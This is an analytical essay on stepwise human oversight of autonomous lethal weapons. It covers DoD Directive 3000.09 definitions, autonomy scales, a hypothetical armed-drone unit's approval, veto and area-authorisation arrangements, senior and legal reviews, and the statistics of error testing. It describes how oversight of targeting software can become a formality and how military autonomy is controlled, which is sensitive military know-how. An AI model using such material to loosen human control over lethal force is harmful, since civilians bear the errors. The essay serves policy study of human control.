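# Stepwise oversight and the allocation of residual risk as weapons become more autonomous

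## What autonomy in lethal missions means and why oversight comes in steps

A weapon is autonomous to the extent that it can carry out parts of an attack without a person's input at that moment. A homing missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by the firing crew has some autonomy, and armies have used such missiles for decades. A drone that finds and attacks a tank that nobody has pointed out to it has far more.

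Oversight here means everything people do to keep these weapons within the law and their commanders' intentions. This includes testing the weapons, limiting where and when they may fire, approving, monitoring and aborting strikes, and investigating afterwards. Even good oversight lets some mistakes through, so the question of how much human involvement each degree of autonomy calls for is hard to separate from the question of who may decide that the remaining danger is tolerable.

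### One attack, from detection to damage assessment

A hypothetical unit that hunts armoured vehicles with armed drones would follow the sequence that US forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or more loosely the "kill chain".

1. Find. A surveillance drone films the edge of a wood. Software that developers have trained on labelled images marks one shape as a possible vehicle. Without it, an analyst has to watch the video.
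2. Fix. Software works out the shape's coordinates, compares the picture with radar or intercepted radio traffic, and gives the shape a label: armoured vehicle, lorry, tractor.
3. Track. The camera follows the vehicle as it moves, and software keeps the same label on it when it passes behind trees.
4. Target. Most of the judgment sits here. The unit has to rank this vehicle against others, pick a weapon, estimate who else is nearby, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may use force), and then decide. Software can do the ranking, suggest the weapon and draft the strike order. It can also make the decision, if people let it.
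5. Engage. An armed drone flies to the spot and dives. Software can navigate, time the attack and steer the last stretch even after jamming has cut the radio link.
6. Assess. A camera records the result, and software compares images from before and after and proposes "destroyed", "damaged" or "missed". A wrong answer here can lead to a second strike on the same place.

Developers are working on software to take over tasks in combat missions. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list the tasks it could take over in uncrewed combat aircraft, from navigation and fuel use to target selection, weapons release and damage assessment. They argue that each task brings its own problems, so debating "military AI" as a single topic is unproductive.

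But the tasks affect one another, because a mistake in one carries over into later ones. If the software labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle while fixing its position, the officer who approves the strike may see only a red symbol on a map, with no indication that the label was uncertain.

### Who selects the target

The most detailed public definitions of weapon autonomy come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They classify weapons by who selects the target, so a technically crude weapon can count as autonomous.

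An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that a person has selected. It may still find and rank candidate targets, time the shot and home in by itself.

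A decision-support system is software, not a weapon. It proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such systems: taking in data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, sharing a common picture, connecting to existing equipment, and automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, which goes beyond advice. Wood and colleagues describe a much-discussed example, the Israeli system Lavender, which scores individuals by their phone records, social media links and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. The bomb used in such an attack may be an ordinary guided one with little or no autonomy.

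Journalists and diplomats more often describe autonomy in terms of loops. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop" who can watch and halt it, and a fully autonomous one leaves the human "out of the loop". These terms are convenient, but they obscure the fact that a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under the directive, since it will fire unless somebody stops it.

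The wording about groups affects how the drone unit's weapons are classified. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank, because that is a general class. So an operator who sends a drone after the four vehicles she has just watched drive into a wood is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends it to attack any armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square, she is using an autonomous one, even if the drone and its software are identical. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The current wording leaves open whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

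Orders can also change whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security takes this to mean that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody has chosen to let it act alone. That is right about use, but when the Pentagon decides which weapons need senior approval, it treats one that can operate either way as autonomous. Jamming makes the distinction even less clear. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that take over when a drone loses its radio link, and whether the resulting attack is autonomous depends on whether the pilot had already picked the target.

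### How far autonomy had reached by late 2026

Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns decision support. By early that year, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations by region or function) held licences for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning software. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to give Maven stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 one Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States carried out precision strikes at a rate unprecedented in its modern history. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, tentatively links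 that pace to AI.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the doctrine foresees software starting some steps of the process under human supervision, whereas earlier rules had a person start each one. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that final human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because the software shortens the time in which anyone could intervene.

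Evidence on weapons that choose their own targets is patchier. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia fielded one in February 2025, a loitering munition called the V2U that can reportedly find and attack targets with no radio link. Senior US officials have not confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons, and US policy does not forbid them. Even so, the United States is fairly clearly moving toward more autonomous warfare. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare to begin work. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The definitions may change too, because the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. Within a week, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary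 to ask what would protect troops and allies if the rewrite cut testing or human judgment. No revised text appears to be public as of early December.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war puts three duties on anyone who attacks, whatever the weapon. The fullest statement of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts these duties for its own forces.

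- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage you expect.
- Precautions: take every feasible step to check that the target is what you think it is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be wrong.

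Some of these duties are easier to hand over to software than others. Telling a tank from a tractor is partly a recognition problem, and testers can measure how well a program does it. Proportionality is harder to hand over, because the value of destroying one vehicle depends on the commander's plan, which a camera cannot see. The duty to take precautions lasts until impact, so a person or a machine must be able to notice a change and still be able to stop the attack.

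The three duties stay with people, and none comes with a permitted error rate. Directive 3000.09 applies the law of war to those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, a Modern War Institute article on AI in targeting, states that commanders are directly responsible for proportionality, so a program is a liability if they cannot inspect its reasoning.

### Why one rule does not fit every weapon

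A rule that a person must approve every strike is easy to state, and any later loosening of it would be obvious, but it would make some defences too slow. A subsonic missile flying just above the waves comes over a warship's radar horizon at very roughly 25 kilometres and reaches the ship in under a minute and a half. If several arrive together, a crew that must approve each interception will probably lose the ship. This is why air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot have been able since the 1980s to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, once their operators switch them to that mode.

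The rule that suits the ship, under which the weapon fires unless somebody stops it, is harder to justify for a drone searching a town for armoured vehicles. The drone can often circle for several minutes, so speed is a much weaker reason not to wait for a person's approval. Over open sea, few civilian objects move like an anti-ship missile, though airliners are the obvious worry, and an interceptor fired at a false radar echo usually wastes only the interceptor. In a town, buses, ambulances and farm machinery share the streets with the drone's targets, and a strike on one of them can't be undone.

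The two weapons differ in the time available, the civilians present and the chance of undoing a mistake. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief similarly criticizes blanket "human in the loop" policies for treating reversible and irreversible actions alike, and contained and uncontained effects alike. The mission matters too. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, distinguishes between attacks on critical targets, protection and terrain denial. A weapon that closes off a valley may wait there for days, and civilians can walk in long after the commander who approved it last checked the area.

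Governments have mostly defined the human role with flexible words like "appropriate", which can cover almost anything. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every engagement. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, there is no "one-size-fits-all level", and the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

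The strict rule can also become a formality. According to reporting on Lavender cited by The Cipher Brief, operators were under pressure to strike quickly and approved names they had no time to check. Having a person in the loop therefore made little difference to what happened.

Stepwise oversight is meant to keep the flexibility without the vagueness. Each step defines what the machine may do and what people must do before, during and after it acts. A step applies only within an operating envelope, which is the set of target types, area, time, weather, communications and other conditions for which the system is approved. On the ship, a step might allow automatic fire against incoming missiles for as long as the threat lasts, with a watch officer able to halt it and a review of the logs afterwards. Over the town, a person might have to confirm every target from live video. Several scales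 of autonomy exist for defining such steps. Because orders and software settings can change what a weapon does, the same drone may move up or down a step from one week to the next.

### Hazards, safeguards and what is left over

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, safeguards and residual risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the drone's software sometimes mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle. A safeguard is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as better training images, a ban on flying near villages, or an operator who checks the video. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place.

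Directive 3000.09 accepts that some risk of unintended engagements will remain. It defines minimising failure as reducing these engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and notes that the lowest possible risk would mean never engaging at all. It doesn't give a figure for "acceptable".

Suppose that the software in the invented drone unit proposes 400 engagements in one month, a figure that describes no real weapon. Of these, 392 are against lawful targets. The other 8, or 2%, are against targets that are not lawful, which might be a tractor, an ambulance, or an armoured vehicle whose crew is surrendering. If nothing stops those proposals, the unit makes 8 wrong attacks that month.

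If operators check every proposal and catch six of the eight wrong ones, two wrong attacks remain. The operators will also turn down some of the 392 good targets or reach them too late. If faster software raises the number of proposals to 4,000 a month without changing its accuracy, the error rate is still 2%, but the same operators now have 80 wrong proposals to catch and a tenth of the time to spend on each proposal.

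## How autonomy is divided into steps

In the hypothetical drone unit, operators check every proposed attack. The unit could instead let the drones attack unless an operator objects, or let them find and attack targets unsupervised. Engineers began to number such arrangements in the 1970s for unarmed machines, and armed forces later adopted the idea.

### Ten levels and four functions

The most influential scale comes from a study of underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later reworded the list, which now usually appears in roughly this form:

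1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
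9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

For a weapon, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the attack does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the operator learns after the missile has struck.

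Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. They never intended the levels as a guide to design.

A single level of autonomy also poorly describes an attack in which software does one part and a person does the next. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the drone unit, these functions are filming the wood, labelling a shape as an armoured vehicle, deciding to strike it and flying the drone into it.

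The four ratings can differ widely. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal. They had a lot of autonomy in flying and much less in choosing what to hit. A headquarters that lets software choose targets and then sends piloted aircraft to bomb them has the opposite profile. The two might get the same overall rating, even though a navigation error would probably make a drone miss, while a targeting error would send a crew to bomb the wrong building.

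The distinction also matters when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it and sometimes failed. Automating the execution helped most while the computer worked, but after a failure, people who no longer did that part themselves recovered worse. The task did not involve weapons, so the size of the effect for drone crews is unknown.

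### Scales written for weapons

These engineering scales don't tell anyone how much automation is acceptable. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, tried to answer that question for weapons in 2021. They started from meaningful human control, the much-used standard in treaty talks that people must keep real influence over each use of force. Diplomats dispute its exact content. For Amoroso and Tamburrini it means that a person can catch the weapon's mistakes, that courts can hold somebody criminally responsible for a war crime, and that the decision to kill comes from a human being. Their five levels adapt an earlier list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

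1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals set before launch, with no further human involvement.

Under the proposal, every weapon stays at level 1 or 2 by default unless states agree internationally on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. Each exception would be an if-then rule with conditions about the mission, the place and the machine. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming missiles or shells and its surroundings are predictable enough, then level 4 is enough. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people chose during planning, or in places like the high seas and deserts where there are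 no civilians. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they move the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2.

Level 5 is ruled out unless the area and time are so limited that investigators could still trace each targeting decision to a person. A salvo fired at one specific line of tanks would qualify. A missile that searches a "kill box", an area marked out by its operator, is a borderline case, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt it. They note that the British military also had doubts about such a weapon. An early version of its Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, which didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore asked for a laser-guided mode that let people pick the target.

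This scheme depends on states agreeing on the exceptions as well as the default. A treaty with the default but no exceptions would outlaw the automatic ship defences that Amoroso and Tamburrini consider acceptable.

In April 2026, Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University proposed another five levels in *Losing the Loop*. Their levels cover advice as well as weapons, and each comes with a human role, a risk and something people must do about that risk.

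| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check it |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts outcomes | Decide, with some reliance on the ranking | Too few options, early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
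| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set limits | Watch and intervene | Passive monitoring | Hold reviews and intervene at set points |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Design and authorise in advance | Responsibility spread too thinly | Build in constraints and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation, unclear attribution and command | Test before deployment, set limits in doctrine |

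The table shows that human work moves to an earlier stage as autonomy increases. At level 1, an operator questions a recommendation, whereas at level 4, people make the important decisions before launch. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because a machine does more. They would let commanders adjust the level to the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high.

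Applying the table to a real weapon is harder, because the "limited tasks" of level 3 could mean changing course or firing. The researchers also assigned the risks using their own judgment, without measurements.

Annett and Giordano had been more exact seven months earlier in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), where they warned that autonomy in one function does not make the whole system autonomous. They asked people who call a system autonomous to state which functions they mean, within what limits, and how this works in practice. They would give software more latitude in sorting sensor data, but wanted immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. It's hard to see where that approval would fit into levels 4 and 5 of the newer table.

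### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had rejected such scales long before. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". A task force of the board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them "counter-productive". By the task force's account, the armed services had turned Sheridan's vocabulary into roadmaps for building uncrewed vehicles. Developers then worked on reaching the next level when they should have been working out how the machine and its operator could do the job together. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services had to add staff to compensate.

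The task force also thought that levels of autonomy misdescribe what happens on a mission. A system can be at several levels at once, and the division of work changes between phases of a mission and between levels of command. In the drone unit, a drone may navigate entirely by itself while its operator chooses the target and software at brigade headquarters sends other drones to new sectors without human approval. If jamming then cuts the radio link, a drone that needed approval a minute earlier may continue on its own.

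The Defense Science Board wanted designers to write down, for each phase and level of command, which mental tasks go to the computer and which to a person, rather than use levels of autonomy. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs. For instance, software tuned for expected conditions gives more precise results but handles unexpected conditions less well.

These objections are strong against levels as a design tool, but weaker against using them to grant permission. The task force thought the Pentagon was making too little use of autonomy, and its complaint about levels concerned how to build systems, not who may authorise an attack. A commander still needs a short way to tell a crew what its drones may do today, and crews can learn three named arrangements more easily than a new allocation of tasks for every flight. But someone still has to write out the allocation each name stands for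 and state what happens when conditions change in mid-flight.

### Whether the targeting software counts

Before writing that down, the drone unit would have to decide whether "the system" means only the drone or also the software that put a vehicle on the operator's list. Analysts have argued over the same question since the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The order set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and requires annual reviews after that.

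*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon system by applying the directive's existing test to any agent, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one. The argument starts with Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through Delta, a program that combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors. CSIS expects software of this kind to choose targets and assign weapons by itself before long. If it does, a rule that covers only the drone would not cover the software making those decisions.

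That seems right, but the proposal would change less than it appears to. It keeps the condition that no human intervenes, so the definition would still exclude targeting software that sends every recommendation to an officer for approval.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about this software. In their example, an analyst asks a program for ways to strike a target. The target is about to move, so the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already in the area. The new plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius, and the program gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. A commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape. They make the decision, but they have little time to check the options or the estimate the software supplied.

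Rosen and Anderson-Samways would therefore add to the directive duties covering decision-support systems. Someone in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI had generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The software would have to keep a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the software as they review a weapon.

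Just Security more cautiously proposes keeping the existing definitions and having the Pentagon explain how they apply. One of its examples is "agentic warfare", a term Scale AI uses for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several stages. It isn't clear which of the directive's categories would cover these systems. Autonomy may also come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, which would make rules written for single weapons harder to apply.

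A very wide definition would also cause problems. At one point CSIS describes the directive's new scope as any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Software that plans fuel deliveries might meet that description. Wood and colleagues' warning against lumping military AI together applies here, because a program that nominates targets and a seeker that guides a drone over its last kilometre fail in different ways and need different tests.

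It is probably best to leave the definition of a weapon roughly as it is, and to make each oversight step cover the targeting software as well as the weapon. An operator can only judge what the software shows her, whether or not lawyers call that software a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini count level 2 on their scale as strong human control, but a person who chooses among four suggested targets never sees the ones the software left out.

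### What a step has to fix

If the drone unit's orders read only "supervised autonomy against armoured vehicles", a crew could follow them exactly and still do things the commander never meant to allow. To prevent this, the definition of each step has to specify seven things.

- Functions. The order must state what software may do at each stage of the attack, including in the programs that feed the drone. Otherwise "supervised" might describe the flight and not the choice of target.
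- Target types. "Armoured vehicles" could include an armoured ambulance or a wreck. The list has to match what testers have shown the software can recognise.
- Area. A recognition program that works on open ground may fail in a town, and the number of civilians differs too.
- Duration. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that hunts for radars, can loiter for up to nine hours, by which time the commander's last check of the area may be badly out of date.
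- Number of engagements. Without a cap, a faulty drone force can keep attacking until someone notices or it runs out of drones.
- Means of stopping. A radio command is useless under jamming, so the drone also needs limits that it can enforce by itself.
- Human duties. Someone must have the job of checking the area beforehand, watching the attack and reviewing the recordings, with the time and equipment to do it.

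A cap of ten engagements limits the worst case to ten wrong attacks, however bad the software turns out to be. If 2% of attacks are wrong and the errors are independent, ten attacks carry about an 18% chance of at least one wrong attack (1 − 0.98^10). But software errors often aren't independent. A program that mistakes one model of tractor for an armoured vehicle will probably make the same mistake at every farm that owns one.

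### Three steps for the drone unit

The unit could write its steps as follows. The figures are invented, and a real unit would have to justify each one with tests.

| | Approve each attack | Supervise with a veto | Authorise an area and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software may | Find, label and track vehicles, propose attacks, fly to the approved vehicle | Do all this, and also choose the target and attack after a 30-second warning | Choose targets and attack without warning |
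| Targets | Armoured vehicles that the operator has confirmed on live video | Listed models that the software has passed tests on | The same listed models |
| Area | The brigade's whole sector | Open farmland away from villages | One 3 km square that recent surveillance shows to be free of civilians |
| Duration | Two minutes per approval | Four hours | 30 minutes |
| Attacks allowed | One per approval | Ten | Four |
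| Means of stopping | Operator aborts; drone breaks off if it loses sight of the vehicle | Operator vetoes or aborts; drone breaks off if the link drops | Drone enforces the time, boundary and attack limits; operator recalls it if the link works |
| People must | Check the target, nearby civilians and the rules of engagement every time; review a sample of recordings | Watch at most two drones each, veto doubtful attacks, review every recording | Check the area before launch, watch it by other means, review every recording before the next launch |

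The three arrangements depend on the radio link to different degrees. Once an operator has approved a particular vehicle, the drone can finish the attack without a link because a person has already picked the target. But nobody can then call it off if a civilian car pulls up alongside, so a more cautious unit would make the drone break off when it loses the link. The case for breaking off is much stronger when the operator's role is to veto attacks, because a veto that can't reach the drone can't stop it. Authorising an area is the only arrangement of the three that keeps working under constant jamming, which is the main reason a unit would want it.

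Each step would also have a different safeguard against the 8 wrong proposals among the month's 400. Under approval, a wrong attack happens only if an operator approves it, while under a veto it happens unless the operator rejects it within 30 seconds. When a commander has authorised an area, nobody checks individual targets, so the limits on place, time and number are the only safeguard. At four attacks per authorisation, 400 attacks would take 100 authorisations, each with roughly an 8% chance of at least one wrong attack.

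Even that figure could mislead the commander who signs. The 2% is a share of the software's proposals, so it depends on how many real targets are present. If the tanks have left the square and only two tractors remain, every attack the drones make there could be wrong.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the three arrangements are at about levels 5, 6 and 7. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that needs approval for each target would be semi-autonomous, and one that works under a veto or an area authorisation would be autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow none of the three by default. The drones loiter, rely on learned recognition and attack vehicles with people inside, so without an international exception an operator would have to select the target herself or choose it from several that the software suggested, rather than approve or reject a single proposal.

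## What evidence allows a move to greater autonomy

Suppose the drone unit has spent a month approving every attack, and its commander now wants the veto arrangement, under which a drone strikes after 30 seconds unless an operator objects. During that month, the operators had time to check each proposal and caught six of the software's eight wrong ones. They will probably catch fewer in 30 seconds. Before the unit switches, someone should show that the software has improved enough, or that the new operating envelope is easy enough, to make up for the extra errors they are likely to miss.

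At a decision point like this, the people who want the change submit evidence. An official examines it and can approve the change, refuse it, or approve it within narrower limits. The drone unit would need to submit test results for the listed vehicle models on similar farmland, the record of wrong attacks so far, a legal review, and proof that crews have practised vetoing. If nobody has tested the software on thermal images, the official might allow the veto arrangement by day and refuse it at night.

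### The Pentagon's senior review

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public example of such a gate. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), citing the Washington Post, wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that by late September the government had not published the update the White House ordered in June, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

According to Lawfare, the directive only specifies which weapons need a further review on top of the ordinary bureaucratic process. Many people inside and outside the Pentagon mistakenly believe that it bans certain weapons.

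An autonomous weapon normally goes through this review twice. The first review comes before formal development, which begins when the technology has matured and engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, which means giving troops the weapon for operational use, even if it is a prototype. An army therefore can't skip the review by calling a weapon experimental and sending it into combat.

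Three officials have to agree at each of two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group with members from the testing, legal and AI offices, among others, supports them and advises programmes on whether they need a review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the group would help weapons programmes more than hinder them.

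| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish attacks within the intended limits, or else break off or ask the operator | No separate criterion |
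| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use take account of it | Tests match the possible consequences of an unintended attack |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that developers can reprogram it quickly |
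| Operators | No separate criterion | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles and its responsible-AI plan | The weapon's deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

None of these criteria contains a number, although the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objected that the text doesn't make clear who will determine the "appropriate level" of human judgment. The three officials evidently determine it for a weapon as a whole, but the text still doesn't make clear who determines it for a particular unit on a particular day.

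A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no rule requiring one.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four classes of weapon don't need the senior review, although they still go through the ordinary approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
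- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people on them, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects such as missiles and drones as targets
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

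The warship's missile defences belong to the exempt class that protects crewed platforms. The drone unit's weapons fit none of the four exempt classes, because the unit goes out to find and attack targets. They would need the review even if the operators approved every attack, because the same drones can also attack without approval.

The senior review comes before the unit's first combat flight, and if the approval covers all three arrangements, moving from one to the next triggers no new review. Commanders must keep to the conditions under which the weapon was tested and approved, but within those limits the directive lets them choose the arrangement. An army that wants a review at every step has to add the lower-level reviews itself.

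The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how their owners intend to use them, but a unit in the field may use them differently. Just Security recounts the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone whose maker says a person carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous there, which the maker disputes. Under the directive, American commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon this way.

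In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, and Congress must be notified of each waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require other evidence in place of the review. A waiver removes the need for the senior approvals, but the separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers review it still apply.

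### The legal review

The legal review covers more weapons than the senior review. The armed services must obtain it for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to buy or modify, including the classes exempt from senior review, and it must address all applicable domestic and international law. Many other states must conduct a similar review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires them to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own rules.

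Lawyers reviewing a weapon have traditionally asked whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it can be aimed at a military target. A rifle passes easily, and the soldier who fires it then judges whether each shot is lawful. When a weapon chooses its own targets, the lawyers also have to assess part of that judgment in advance, because the weapon itself must distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

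The lawyers can't answer that without test data, and their answer may hold only for some places. Software that mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles might be lawful to use on an empty steppe but indiscriminate in a town, so the legal opinion has to specify the conditions of use it covers. A retrained recognition program is arguably a modification that needs a new opinion. Lawyers also can't determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate.

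### What a clean test can prove

Testers can show that software mistakes are probably rarer than some figure, but not that they never happen. The figure depends on how many trials the testers run.

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

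Showing with 95% confidence that the software's error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The 95% is the minimum chance that software with an error rate of 1% or worse would fail the 299-trial test, not the chance that the weapon is safe.

The drone unit's software, which is wrong in 2% of its proposals, would almost certainly fail, making about six errors in 299 trials. Under the current arrangement, two wrong attacks get through among roughly 394, or about 0.5%. If hurried operators vetoed none of the wrong attacks, the software alone would need an error rate of 0.5% to match that, and showing this takes 598 clean trials. If they could still veto half, an error rate of 1% would be enough, and showing that takes 299. So nobody can set the software's pass mark without first measuring what share of wrong attacks hurried operators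 would veto.

Good software can also fail the test. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. Testers can allow one error if they decide so beforehand, but they then need 473 trials to establish the 1% bound. They can't let the developer repeat the test until a run comes out clean, because a program with a 1% error rate would have about an even chance of passing by its fourteenth attempt.

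The trials also have to include tractors, ambulances and surrendering crews, because the dangerous mistake is attacking the wrong target. Flying the drone past 299 tanks tests only whether it recognises tanks. If it passes 299 civilian vehicles and attacks none, the upper bound on its rate of wrong attacks is 1% per encounter, at 95% confidence. A unit whose drones pass 500 civilian vehicles a month could still expect up to five wrong attacks in that month. A rate per encounter has the advantage of not changing when the tanks leave the area.

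### When the result stops applying

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the conditions from which testers drew their trials, so a bound from tests in summer fields doesn't apply in snow. Three kinds of terrain, two seasons, and jamming on or off make 12 combinations, which would require 3,588 trials at 299 each. Much of that testing would have to happen in simulation, which the directive favours whenever feasible after a weapon's first operational tests, but a simulation includes only the objects, such as tractors, that its designers thought to add.

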